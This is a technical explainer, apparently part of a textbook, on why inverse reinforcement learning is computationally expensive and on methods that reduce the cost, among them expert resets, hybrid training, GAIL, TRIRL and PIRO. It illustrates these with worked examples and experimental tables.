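Policy iteration is the better choice when the decision-maker looks far ahead and the number of states is moderate.

Both methods can also start from the solution for the previous reward, which is called a warm start. Suppose the new reward differs from the old one by at most 1% of the largest possible reward. The largest possible error in the old values is then 1% of the largest possible error in a starting guess of zero. This saves the first 458 of the 687 sweeps, or two thirds of the computation. Warm starts help most late in a run, when the reward hardly changes between rounds.

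### Rust's nested fixed point algorithm

Economists have faced the same computational burden since 1987, when Rust introduced the nested fixed point algorithm, the maximum likelihood form of maximum causal entropy IRL. For every trial setting of the reward's parameters, the inner loop finds the fixed point of the soft Bellman equations, the values that another sweep would leave unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the approach "the right thing to do, statistically" but identifies computation as the problem.

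In 2012, Su and Judd proposed a method without the inner loop. It treats the values as extra unknowns and maximises the likelihood with the Bellman equations as constraints. They reported that it was much faster than Rust's algorithm. Rawat and Rust reply that the comparison used value iteration in the inner loop of Rust's algorithm, which is slow when the discount factor is close to 1. They say that with a version of policy iteration instead, the two methods take roughly the same time, and Rust's is faster on test problems with large samples. Rust is defending his own algorithm, but the explanation fits the table above, where the choice of solver changes the amount of computation more than fivefold at a discount factor of 0.999.

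Even with a better solver, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of continuous quantities that make up the state. If we divide each quantity into 20 levels, two quantities give 400 states, four give 160,000 and six give 64 million. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that when states and actions are both continuous, no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. Economists' two-step methods reduce the computation by first estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data, so they do not have to solve the problem again for every reward.

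### When the dynamics are unknown

A learner that does not know the dynamics has to find out where its actions lead, and this exploration can take far longer than the computation. Suppose a learner moves through a tree of corridors, turning left or right at each of 20 steps, and no two paths ever meet. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 end points. One has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, so reaching a wrong end point rules out only that one. Even a learner that never repeats a path needs about 524,000 episodes on average. At one minute per episode, a robot would take about a year to solve the problem for a single reward, while one demonstration would show it all 20 turns.

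Swamy and colleagues prove a lower bound using a tree with |A| actions at each step. The expert always takes the leftmost branch, and the reward class contains one reward for each leaf. In this problem, both the dual and the primal algorithm need on the order of |A|ᵀ interactions to find a policy whose shortfall is less than half the best possible value. In the dual algorithm, each round rewards a single leaf, which the learner has to find. The primal algorithm's average reward may cover several leaves, some possibly chosen more often than others, so the learner still has to visit them all to find the best.

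This worst case depends on two features of the construction. First, the algorithms use the demonstrations only to choose the reward, so the policy search starts without their help. Starting practice episodes in states the expert visited, known as expert resets, removes the need for such a search. Second, the reward class contains only rewards given at the very end. If it also included a reward for each leftmost turn, the learner could test the two branches at each junction in order and find the path in about 40 tries. Rewards for driving are more like these intermediate rewards, because they add up minutes and tolls along the way.

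### A hard problem inside an easier one

In computer science, a reduction solves one problem by calling a solver for another. This is attractive when the second problem is easier, or when good solvers for it already exist. Swamy and colleagues object that IRL solves an easier problem by calling a solver for a harder one, which Wu and Choudhury call "a rather strange inversion".

The objection is weaker when the inner loop takes little compute. Route planners are fast, and the dynamics of a road network are known and almost deterministic. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, in which a team working on Google Maps fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

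Linear-quadratic control also takes little computation. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic, so the best controller comes from a matrix equation whose size depends on the number of state variables. With six variables, the unknown is a 6 × 6 matrix instead of a table of 64 million values. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) removes the loop in this setting. After a regression on the data, its basic algorithms recover the cost function by solving one convex optimisation problem.

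The inner loop may also be solving a harder problem than it needs to. Swamy and colleagues show that in a dual algorithm, the policy only has to do as well as the expert under each reward. The best policy for an intermediate reward may be nothing like the expert's, and the effort spent finding it can be wasted.

### Exploring once for every reward

The dynamics stay the same when the reward changes, so in principle a learner could explore once and reuse the data for each new reward. Theorists call this reward-free exploration. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to learn dozens of tasks without exploring again for each one.

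Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, apply the idea to IRL, aiming to approximate the whole set of rewards that make the expert optimal. They prove that the number of episodes required is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon, and conclude that IRL is "not much harder than standard RL" in a certain sense. However, their learner also receives information about the expert's choice in every state it reaches while exploring, which makes the setting closer to DAgger than to ordinary IRL.

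Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, need only a fixed set of demonstrations. For any reward r, their algorithm estimates

(value of the best policy under r) − J(π_E, r),

which is how far the expert falls short of optimal. The demonstrations supply the second term, and the exploration data supply the first. Once exploration is over, testing another reward takes planning but no further interaction.

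To estimate this gap to within ε for every possible reward, with probability 1 − δ, the number of exploration episodes is of order

(T³|S||A| / ε²) × ( |S| + log(1/δ) ).

For a small fixed set of rewards, the |S| inside the brackets disappears. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on either bound by more than logarithmic factors. With 1,000 states and δ = 0.05, the bracketed term is about 1,003 for all rewards and 3 for one, so preparing for every reward takes roughly 330 times as much exploration. A single exploration phase therefore saves exploration in a run that would otherwise explore afresh for several hundred rewards.

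*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) reports that a related setting avoids the factor of |S|. In that setting, the data need to be good enough only for rewards fixed before exploration starts, though the learner does not know them yet. An IRL algorithm chooses its rewards after seeing the data, so it cannot rely on this improvement.

These results do not contradict the exponential lower bound, because the tree with 20 steps has about two million states, and a polynomial in two million is still enormous. Lazzati and colleagues also have a version of the algorithm that scales with the number of features instead of the number of states, but they did not test it in experiments. It requires both the rewards and the dynamics to be linear in known features, which they consider too strong an assumption for many real applications. The theory therefore answers only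 part of the objection, because an algorithm need not explore again for every reward, but exploring even once can be far harder than copying a demonstration.

### When the inner loop stops too early

In practice, people often limit the inner loop to a fixed number of steps, so the policy may not have finished learning for the current reward. The outer loop changes the reward whenever the policy does not match the expert, whether the mismatch comes from a wrong reward or from incomplete learning.

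In the commuter example, eight of the ten people took the 20-minute route A and two took the 25-minute route B. When the inner loop was fully solved, their weight on minutes moved steadily towards −0.277. Suppose instead that the policy moves only a tenth of the way to the soft-optimal one after each reward update. The step size is still 0.1, and the policy's movement is measured by the logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's.

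| Round | Weight per minute | Policy's share of A | Share of A if training were finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | −0.67 | 82% | 97% |
| 15 | −0.43 | 90% | 90% |
| 25 | −0.12 | 80% | 64% |

At first the policy uses route A too little, mainly because it is slow to learn. The algorithm responds by raising the penalty weight on delay until it is over twice what it should be. The policy then catches up and uses route A too much, so the weight falls to less than half its correct value. These swings die out, but only slowly.

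The usual check of the feature gap would miss this error. At rounds 8 and 25 the gap is close to zero because the policy's behaviour almost matches the expert's, but the weight is badly wrong. For the new pair of routes that take 20 and 22 minutes, the round 8 weight predicts that 79% of drivers take the faster one and the round 25 weight predicts 56%, compared with 64% for the correct fit.

Wu and Choudhury describe a further effect in actor-critic methods, which train a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates the value of actions. The critic's estimates depend on what the policy would do next. If the policy lags, the critic undervalues the expert's states and gives the policy a weaker signal to move towards them. They varied the policy's learning rate by a factor of 100 in experiments on a small tree. Using the expert's recorded next action in the critic's estimates sped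 up learning considerably when the policy was slow, but made less difference when it could keep up.

Two checks can reveal an unfinished inner loop:

1. **Score the demonstrations under the current reward.** A best policy must score at least as well as the expert, counting any entropy bonus. If the expert scores higher, either the search has not finished or the policy class cannot represent good enough behaviour. This check would expose the lag at round 3 in the commuter example, but not at round 8, when the policy scores slightly better than the expert.
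2. **Freeze the reward and keep training the policy.** If its behaviour changes noticeably, the inner loop stopped too soon. At round 8, the share of drivers on route A would climb from 82% to 97%.

Training the policy for longer or changing the reward more slowly fixes this. With a step size of 0.002 instead of 0.1, the commuters' weight approaches −0.277 without overshooting, but takes hundreds of rounds. The inner loop can be very short if the policy and the reward change at compatible speeds. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method from 2022 that takes one policy-improvement step per reward update and still has a proof of convergence.

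## Cutting the cost by starting from states the expert visited

The tree with 20 junctions is hard to search because every episode starts at the first junction, and the learner usually goes wrong long before it reaches the reward. A single demonstration passes through the right state at every level, and Swamy and colleagues start the learner from these states. A learner that starts at the expert's last junction has one choice left, so it can find the right turn in two tries. These expert resets replace a global search, which may have to cover every path, with a local search around the expert's path. A local search is enough because the policy only has to do as well as the expert under each reward.

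### Training backwards from the last step

Moment matching by dynamic programming (MMDP) trains a separate policy for each step of the episode, in reverse order:

1. Begin with the last step, t = T.
2. Place the learner in a state that the expert visited at step t.
3. Take a random action, then follow the policies already trained for the later steps until the episode ends. Repeat this many times.
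4. Solve the game between reward and policy for step t alone. The reward player looks for a reward under which the expert's action leads to a higher total than the learner's, and the policy player chooses actions that close the gap.
5. Fix the resulting policy and go back to step 2 with t − 1.

Because the actions in step 3 are random, the learner can use the same recorded episodes to evaluate any candidate policy for that step. If the reward in the tree lies at the end of the expert's path, the learner can find it by trying each of the 20 junctions twice, which takes 40 episodes instead of about 524,000.

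In general, the number of interactions needed for one step of MMDP is at most of order

log(|Π||F| / δ) × T³|A|² / ε²

where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, ε is the error allowed in solving the game, and δ is the probability of failure. The algorithm has to estimate a payoff for every pair of policy and reward. Each estimate can vary over a range of about T|A|, so it takes on the order of (T|A|)²/ε² episodes, and each episode lasts up to T steps. Training all T policies multiplies the total by another T.

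This bound is polynomial in the horizon, but it can still be large. With two actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, it is 64 million interactions, ignoring the logarithm and constants, while trying every path of the tree takes only 21 million. At 40 steps, the bound is about 1 billion, while trying every path takes about 44 trillion.

### One policy for the whole episode

For a running robot whose episodes last 1,000 steps, MMDP would need to train 1,000 policies, while no-regret moment matching (NRMM) trains one. In each round, NRMM picks a random time, places the learner in a state the expert visited at that time, takes a random action and follows the current policy to the end of the episode. It then chooses the reward that best separates the demonstrations from the current policy's behaviour, and uses that reward to score the recorded episodes. Finally, like other primal algorithms, it updates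 the policy on the scored data from all rounds so far, with an entropy bonus.

NRMM compares whole episodes to choose the reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that comparing only the stretches after each reset would give noisier estimates, and they found that it also worked less well in practice.

One round of NRMM has the same interaction bound as one step of MMDP. The number of rounds needed depends on the problem, but for many problems the average error after N rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Both algorithms also have dual versions that use the search from expert states as the inner loop.

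### How the quadratic loss comes back

Expert resets can bring back the problem that practice was supposed to solve, a loss that grows with the square of the number of steps. In the earlier example, a car beside a cliff goes over the edge at the first step 10% of the time and loses 10 on average over 100 steps. If MMDP makes this mistake but learns perfect policies for the other steps, its training error is 0.1 at the first step and zero at the other 99, because practice at those steps starts with the car safely on the road. The average error is 0.001, so the loss of 10 equals the average error times 100². With the same average error over 200 steps, the first policy could fail 20% of the time and lose 40.

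Standard IRL would measure an error of 0.1, because all of its practice episodes begin beside the cliff. With expert resets, only one in 100 does. Swamy and colleagues prove that the loss of both MMDP and NRMM is at most the average training error times T², and that no better general bound is possible. In the worst case, using expert resets to reduce exploration therefore means losing the third benefit of IRL, robustness to compounding errors.

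MMDP has the same worst case as cloning but does better on many tasks because it takes the learner's later mistakes into account. Suppose the expert always drives in the middle of three lanes, and each step in the right-hand lane carries a penalty of 1. The learner's policy for the second step drifts one lane to the right 10% of the time, and its later policies keep to their lane. Cloning trains the first step in isolation, so the car stays in the middle and receives a total penalty averaging 9.9 over 100 steps. MMDP runs the later policies during practice, so it learns to move left first, and a drift then only returns the car to the middle lane.

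### Mixing expert resets with normal starts

FILTER, short for "fast inverted loop training via expert resets", starts each practice episode in an expert state with probability α and otherwise in the usual way. It is NRMM when α = 1 and essentially standard IRL when α = 0. Values in between let the learner find the expert's path quickly and still practise reaching it by itself. α can also start at 1 and decrease to 0 during training.

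Swamy and colleagues prove that the best policy from a run of FILTER satisfies

J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ≤ min( εT², ε_RL T )

where ε is the average training error measured from the expert's states and ε_RL is the average shortfall per step measured from the usual start. For T = 100, ε = 0.001 and ε_RL = 0.05, the two terms are 10 and 5, so the loss is at most 5.

The bound does not show that FILTER gets the best of both approaches, because it is stated in terms of the two errors and does not limit how much interaction is needed to make either one small. A policy that does well on the mixture of starts may do badly on one of them, and the known ways to rule this out give useless bounds for neural networks. Nobody has proved that FILTER reaches a small ε_RL without the exponential search that standard IRL may need.

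### What the experiments found

The tests covered three locomotion tasks in the PyBullet simulator (Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah) and two large mazes that a four-legged "ant" has to cross. For locomotion, each learner received 25 demonstrations from an expert trained by RL. Cloning can match the expert with that much data, so Swamy and colleagues made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's chosen action with a random one. They did not add this noise to the demonstrations or the mazes.

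The baselines were cloning and a strengthened version of GAIL, a widely used adversarial method, which always practised from the usual start. Over 10 runs with different random seeds, FILTER outperformed both baselines on four of the five tasks. The comparison did not include MMDP because the episodes could last 1,000 steps.

The best α depended on the task. In locomotion, α = 0.5 worked better than α = 1, perhaps because the robot has to learn to accelerate before it can match the expert's gait. Lowering α gradually was no better than keeping it at 0.5. In the mazes, where finding the way is the main difficulty, α = 1 worked best. Swamy and colleagues recommend a higher α for tasks where exploration is harder.

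Every learner that practised in the mazes began with 10,000 steps of cloning and drew half of its training data from the demonstrations. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports that FILTER scores zero on the large mazes without such mixed training, so resets there needed the expert's actions as well as the expert's states. The GAIL-like baseline had the same help, so the difference between it and FILTER can still be attributed to resets.

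### Using the demonstrations without resets

A robot can usually be put in any state in a simulator, but not in the real world. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot learning to backflip, which nobody can place in mid-air halfway through the flip. Several methods therefore use the demonstrations inside the inner loop without changing the starting states.

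Wu and Choudhury make two small changes to the usual actor-critic inner loop. The first is to add the expert's transitions to the replay buffer, the stored experience that the algorithm trains on, so the learner can train on high-reward states without having to find them. Half of each training batch comes from the expert and half from the learner. Batches with only expert data worked worse, probably because nothing then lowers the estimated value of states the expert avoided.

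The second change is to use the expert's recorded actions in the critic's estimates, so that a lagging policy does not make good states look poor. In the expert's states, the critic combines the two actions as follows:

V(s′) = τ log( exp(Q(s′, expert's action)/τ) + exp(Q(s′, policy's action)/τ) )

This is a smoothed maximum of the two values, and τ sets the amount of smoothing. Keeping the policy's action in the formula helps catch errors, because the policy tends to choose actions that the critic overrates.

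The table shows how many rounds of training each version needed to reach 70% of the expert's return on four robots in the MuJoCo simulator, averaged over five runs.

| Robot | Baseline | With expert transitions | With expert actions as well | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 | 18 times |
| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 | 3.4 times |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 | 2.6 times |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 | 2.1 times |

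Most of the gain on Hopper and HalfCheetah came from the expert's actions. The changes also helped other IRL algorithms, except that on Walker2d one variant matched the expert's states more closely but did not achieve a higher return.

Ren and colleagues extended this approach with two algorithms. HyPE trains on a mixture of expert and learner data and needs no resets, but its guarantee requires strong assumptions about the value functions. HyPER also learns a model of the dynamics from the same mixture, then resets to expert states inside that model. An inaccurate model adds an error that can grow with the square of the horizon. On noisy locomotion tasks with 64 demonstrations, both algorithms reached the expert's level faster than FILTER, and HyPER used 150,000 steps in the real environment, compared with a million for the others. On the large mazes, HyPE did worse than cloning unless it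 could reset in the real environment, while HyPER beat cloning without such resets.

Expert data in the replay buffer shows the learner where the reward is, but does not stop it from looking elsewhere. In the tree, an ordinary RL algorithm may still try every branch before it learns that most are worthless. Wu and colleagues instead use pessimistic value estimates from offline RL, which learns from a fixed dataset. These estimates rate an action as poor unless the data supports it. The learner still acts in the environment after each round and adds the results to its data, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

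The experiments tested four offline RL algorithms on four MuJoCo robots and compared each with ordinary RL that had expert data in its replay buffer. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the pessimistic offline algorithm needed fewer rounds than this baseline to hold 90% of the expert's performance. The other two, both on HalfCheetah, needed more. The differences were sometimes very large, such as 6 rounds against 597 on Walker2d, but each average covers only three or four runs. In a small ant maze, a pessimistic learner reached 97% of the expert's performance, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for ordinary RL with expert data.

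### When the learner cannot do what the expert did

Pessimism and expert resets both keep the learner close to the expert's path, which helps only if the learner can follow that path. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe two ways the learner may fail to do so. First, it may be unable to reach the expert's states. For example, a humanoid robot could learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point, yet never jump high enough to get there. Second, it may reach a state but be unable to continue as the expert did. A robot hand without a sense of touch can bring a peg to the edge of a hole and then fail to insert it.

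A simple test for the first problem is to score the trained policy twice, once from expert states and once from the usual start. If it does well only from expert states, the learner has been practising in situations it doesn't reach by itself.

Expert resets can still work if the learner is flexible enough in the expert's states. To measure this, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues define a quantity called the reward-agnostic policy completeness error. Take any policy π in the learner's class and any reward r in the reward class. Suppose the learner could change its action in one of the expert's states and then continue with π. The error for this pair is

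ε(π, r) = average gain from the best action in each state − largest average gain that any policy in the class can achieve

with both averages taken over the expert's states. The completeness error ε_Π is the largest value of ε(π, r) over all policies and rewards in the two classes.

For example, suppose the expert meets two kinds of junction equally often. Turning left gains 2 points at the first kind, turning right gains 2 at the second, and any other choice gains nothing. A learner that cannot tell the junctions apart from its camera images has to do the same thing at both. It gains at most 1 point on average, while the best actions gain 2, so the error for this policy and reward is 1. A learner that cannot take the expert's exact action but can take an equally good one has no such error. The measure is therefore less strict than realizability, which requires an exact copy.

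With unlimited expert data, their algorithm GUITAR, which runs the backward training of MMDP inside a dual loop, satisfies

J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ≤ T ε_Π + T² ε + T √( log|F| / n )

after n reward updates, where ε is the error of the policy search. More training reduces the second and third terms. The first remains, because it reflects what the learner is unable to do. If ε_Π stays constant as episodes get longer, this loss is linear in the horizon. But ε_Π can be as large as T, in which case the bound is quadratic again. The measure also leaves out whether the learner can recover from a mistake, which Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, though. They cite a proof that without one, no algorithm can guarantee good imitation from a polynomial number of interactions when the expert's policy is outside the learner's class, even if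 it can query the expert.

### Starting from someone else's states

If the learner cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour, it makes more sense to practise in states visited by the best policy it can carry out. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but other data, such as recordings of the same robot doing the task imperfectly, may cover the states it visits. GUITAR can use the states from this data alone or mix them with the expert's, and still learn the reward from the expert's demonstrations.

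Such data help more when they are plentiful and cover the states that the best achievable policy visits. The measure of coverage is the largest ratio, across all states, of the share of time that policy spends in a state to that state's share of the data. If the policy spends 10% of its time in a doorway that makes up only 2% of the data, the ratio is at least 5. A large amount of mediocre data can therefore provide more useful starting points than a few perfect demonstrations that the robot cannot reproduce.

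In one experiment, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues put a barrier in an ant maze so that the learner could not take the expert's route. Of the methods that practised in the environment, only GUITAR solved the maze. FILTER, which kept resetting the ant to states along the blocked route, failed. In a milder version, a time limit kept the learner out of the second half of the maze, and GUITAR learned faster than FILTER. The team also changed the lengths of robots' limbs and the range of their joints. The new bodies did not fit the expert's positions, so expert resets were impossible, but GUITAR still learned faster than standard IRL.

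In these main experiments, the extra data came from the best policy the learner could carry out, which a real project would not have. The results show how much good starting states can help, but a real project's recordings would probably help less.

Adding other starting states also carries a risk. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) proves that PSDP, the method for known rewards on which MMDP is based, can fail if the policy class is not complete, even when the class contains the best policy and the starting states cover everything that matters. When practice starts only in the expert's states and the learner can copy the expert, copying is good enough at every step. With a wider mixture of starting states, a limited policy may give up performance in the states that matter to do better in others.

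### From simulators to real robots

Recent work on robots offers ways to train without arbitrary resets. The 2026 systems below do not infer a reward by IRL, so they provide evidence about starting states but do not show how well these methods would work with a learned reward.

One option is to use resets only in simulation and then transfer the policy to a real robot. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) generate starting states automatically, without demonstrations. The simulated robot may start while reaching for an object, close to it, holding it, or with the object almost in its final place. They used the same reward formula for every task, including screwing a leg into a table. They then used the trained policies to train camera-based ones, which worked on real robots without further training, though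 not reliably. For tasks like these, where a programmer can list the useful situations, good starting states don't have to come from demonstrations.

When the demonstrator is a person, the recorded states first have to be adapted to the robot's body. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) converts a human hand's movements into robot movements that preserve contact with the object, and starts practice from the converted states. This conversion addresses the mismatch between bodies that ruled out FILTER in the experiments with altered limbs.

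The lack of a simulator may also be less of an obstacle than it used to be. *RESET* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds a simulated world from one demonstration and uses it to improve a control program. On the robot that gave the demonstrations, these programs succeeded in 97% of trials, compared with 8% for replaying the recorded movements. The system's programs also ran on three other robots that had no demonstrations of their own.

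If practice has to happen on the real robot, a partial reset can still help. *CRONOS* (2026) studies robots that learn one task after another in the same scene, and finds that they learn less efficiently when someone restores the scene less often. Returning only the arm to its usual starting position made learning substantially more efficient, and the robot can do that without human help. The policies in these tests had been pre-trained on demonstrations that typically began from a fixed arm position, so this reset returned the robot to a state its demonstrators had used.

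## Cutting the cost by not solving each problem in full

Expert resets shorten each policy search, but the algorithm still searches again for every reward. The methods below either stop the search early or skip it. Stopping early can distort the reward, as the commuter example showed, so the methods that do this correct for the unfinished search.

### Reweighting the trips of an unfinished policy

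Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, put the reward update inside the policy search. The policy takes one small step, the reward changes, and the policy takes another step. Their model gives each trajectory τ a probability of exp(r(τ))/Z, where r(τ) is its total reward and Z is the sum of exp(r(τ)) over all possible trajectories. The log-likelihood per demonstration is then

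average of r(τ) over the demonstrations − log Z.

Nobody can list every possible movement of a robot arm, so the algorithm estimates Z from M trajectories of the current policy:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(r(τ)) / q(τ)

Here q(τ) is the probability that the current policy produces τ. Dividing by q(τ), which is called importance sampling, gives more weight to trajectories that the policy rarely produces.

The correct weight for the ten commuters makes route A four times as likely as route B. Suppose the policy still chooses each route half the time, so 100 practice trips include 50 on each. Each trip on A gets a weight of 4/0.5 = 8 and each trip on B gets 1/0.5 = 2, which makes A's weighted share 80%. A finished search would give the same share, even though this policy has not learned anything yet.

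The correction is unreliable when the policy rarely produces the behaviour that the current reward favours. If the policy takes A only 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 trips include none on A, which makes A's estimated share zero. With two trips on A, the estimate is 89%. The policy therefore has to keep improving so that its trajectories cover that behaviour.

Finn and colleagues tested the method on a real robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. The robot placed a plate in a dish rack successfully in every trial, while an earlier method that sampled from a fixed distribution always failed. The robot had cracked a plate when using a hand-written cost function. On a harder task, pouring almonds into a cup, the policy trained alongside the reward succeeded 84.7% of the time, but a new policy trained on the finished reward succeeded only 34% of the time. The reward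 was accurate only near the trajectories used to learn it, so for difficult tasks Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward.

### Replacing the reward with a classifier

Ho and Ermon (2016) proved in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that maximum causal entropy IRL followed by RL produces a policy whose occupancy measure is as close as possible to the expert's. The occupancy measure, d(s, a), is the discounted amount of time a policy spends taking action a in state s. The penalty on the reward determines what counts as close. An algorithm can therefore match the occupancy measures directly, without first learning a reward.

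Their method, GAIL, trains a discriminator D alongside the policy. D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a state and action came from the expert and not from the learner. The objective is

min over π, max over D, of E_expert[ log D(s, a) ] + E_π[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH(π)

where λ sets the size of the entropy bonus. Each round runs the policy, improves the discriminator on the new data, and takes one limited policy step towards behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. No round solves an RL problem in full.

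For a given policy, the best discriminator is

D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / ( d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a) )

and log D serves as the reward. With 80% of the commuters on route A, it changes with the learner's behaviour as follows:

| Learner's share of A | D for A | D for B | Reward for A minus reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | +0.77 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.46 | 0.80 | −0.56 |

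The discriminator provides a signal for adjusting the learner's current behaviour. Once the learner matches the expert, both routes have the same score, so training a new policy on the final discriminator would not favour the faster one. (With an entropy bonus, the final scores differ slightly.) The scores also depend on the dynamics, which affect how often a policy reaches each state. For these reasons, the discriminator is not a reusable reward, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* does not fully count GAIL as IRL. A later variant, AIRL, changes the form of the discriminator to recover a reward that transfers.

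GAIL is unstable because its reward keeps changing during training. If the policy overshoots, the reward reverses, and the two can oscillate instead of settling. A discriminator that is too accurate also causes trouble, because it scores nearly everything the learner does close to zero, and the scores then don't show which mistakes are smaller. People who use GAIL therefore have to balance the training speeds of the policy and the discriminator.

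### Correcting the reward to fit the policy

Ten years after guided cost learning and GAIL, both from 2016, *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRIRL, a method that takes small policy steps and still has an exact solution after each one. A trust region is a limit on how far the policy may move in one update. TRIRL moves the policy as far as this limit allows, then changes the reward to one for which the new policy is already optimal.

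Suppose the current policy π_old is soft-optimal for the current reward r, and the outer loop proposes a new reward r̃. The limited search maximises

J(π, r̃) + H(π) − η × (KL divergence of π from π_old)

where η is the price of moving away from the old policy. The KL term equals −H(π) minus the expected total of log π_old, so we can rewrite the objective as

(1 + η) H(π) + J(π, r̃ + η log π_old).

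Dividing by 1 + η gives an ordinary soft-optimal problem with the reward (r̃ + η log π_old)/(1 + η). Because π_old is soft-optimal for r,

log π_old(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

The last two terms are reward shaping, which does not affect the soft-optimal policy, so we can drop them. What remains is

(r̃ + ηr) / (1 + η) = r + (r̃ − r) / (1 + η).

The limited search therefore finds a policy that is the complete solution for a smaller change of reward in the same direction. If η is 1, this smaller change is half the size of the proposed one.

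Suppose the commuters' weight on minutes starts at 0, so they split evenly between the routes, and the outer loop proposes −0.277. With η = 1, the policy moves only to 67% on route A. That share is exactly soft-optimal for a weight of −0.139, so TRIRL records −0.139 and continues from there. This keeps the reward matched to the current policy, which it was not in the earlier example.

The full algorithm starts with a reward of zero and a uniformly random policy, then repeats these steps:

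1. Run the policy and train a classifier to separate its behaviour from the demonstrations. The classifier's output before conversion to a probability, g(s, a), estimates log( d_E(s, a) / d_π(s, a) ).
2. Propose the reward r̃ = (1 − ε) r + εβg, where ε is the step size and β sets how much matching the expert counts relative to entropy.
3. Improve the policy for r̃ within the trust region and note the value of η.
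4. Shrink the step to ε′ = ε/(1 + η) and set the reward to (1 − ε′) r + ε′βg.

Unlike GAIL, TRIRL adds each classifier's output to a reward that keeps most of its earlier value. It also benefits from an accurate classifier. On the Ant robot, TRIRL performed well whether the classifier trained much less or much more than the policy, whereas GAIL was highly sensitive to the relative amount of training.

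Diwan and colleagues compared TRIRL with five other methods on eight simulated robot tasks, using 20 random seeds and tuning each method separately for each task. On a scale where the expert scores about 1, TRIRL's interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) was 0.788. The next best method, GAIL, scored 0.330, so the reported improvement is 2.4-fold. The version of TRIRL that scored 0.788 enforces the trust region separately in every state, which departs slightly from the theory. A version closer to the theory scored 0.629, or 1.9 times GAIL's score.

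They also tested GAIL with the same trust-region machinery and TRIRL without its reward correction. Both did poorly, so the correction seems to matter. TRIRL's finished reward could be reused, but with some loss in performance. New policies trained on it from scratch scored 0.63 on Ant and 0.70 on HalfCheetah, compared with 0.91 and 0.83 for the policies trained alongside it. In the same comparison, AIRL's score on Ant fell from 0.59 to 0.10.

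TRIRL still needs a fast simulator. Its training runs took tens of millions of steps on most tasks and up to about 300 million on the Unitree robots. On Ant, TRIRL took 71 to 82 seconds per million steps, depending on how many past classifiers it stored, compared with 51 seconds for GAIL. The guarantee of steady improvement also assumes exact classifiers and exact solutions within the trust region, which neural networks do not provide. Training may not converge if the trust region is too wide, and may take far too long if it is too narrow.

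### Limiting the reward step instead

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, restrict the reward instead of the policy. Their theoretical framework, TRRO, tries to make the demonstrations more likely at every update. Computing the likelihood of a new reward requires a new optimal policy, so TRRO keeps the old policy fixed and uses the shortfall

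J(π_E, r_new) − J(π_old, r_new)

as a local approximation. Near the old reward, its value and slope match those of the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. Chen and colleagues prove that the true log-likelihood is at least this approximation minus C times the largest change in the reward of any state and action. If an update raises that lower bound, it must also raise the likelihood.

This guarantee assumes that the policy is exactly optimal before each reward update, so the inner loop is still needed. The constant C is very large because it contains a term divided by (1 − γ)⁴. If no reward changes by more than x, the shortfall can rise by at most 2x/(1 − γ), while the penalty is at least 2|A|x/(1 − γ)². The penalty always outweighs this rise, so the lower bound is highest when the reward does not change.

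The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with a much smaller coefficient that it adjusts during training. It alternates a few rounds of policy improvement with a few gradient steps on the reward, and penalises large changes. Neither shortcut preserves the guarantee, so the evidence for PIRO comes from its experiments. The table shows some of the average returns over five runs, with one demonstration per task. ML-IRL, an earlier method, alternates single steps on the policy and the reward without this penalty.

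| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 1,632 | 997 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 418 | 508 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 1,034 | 3,536 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Large ant maze | 11.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.8 |

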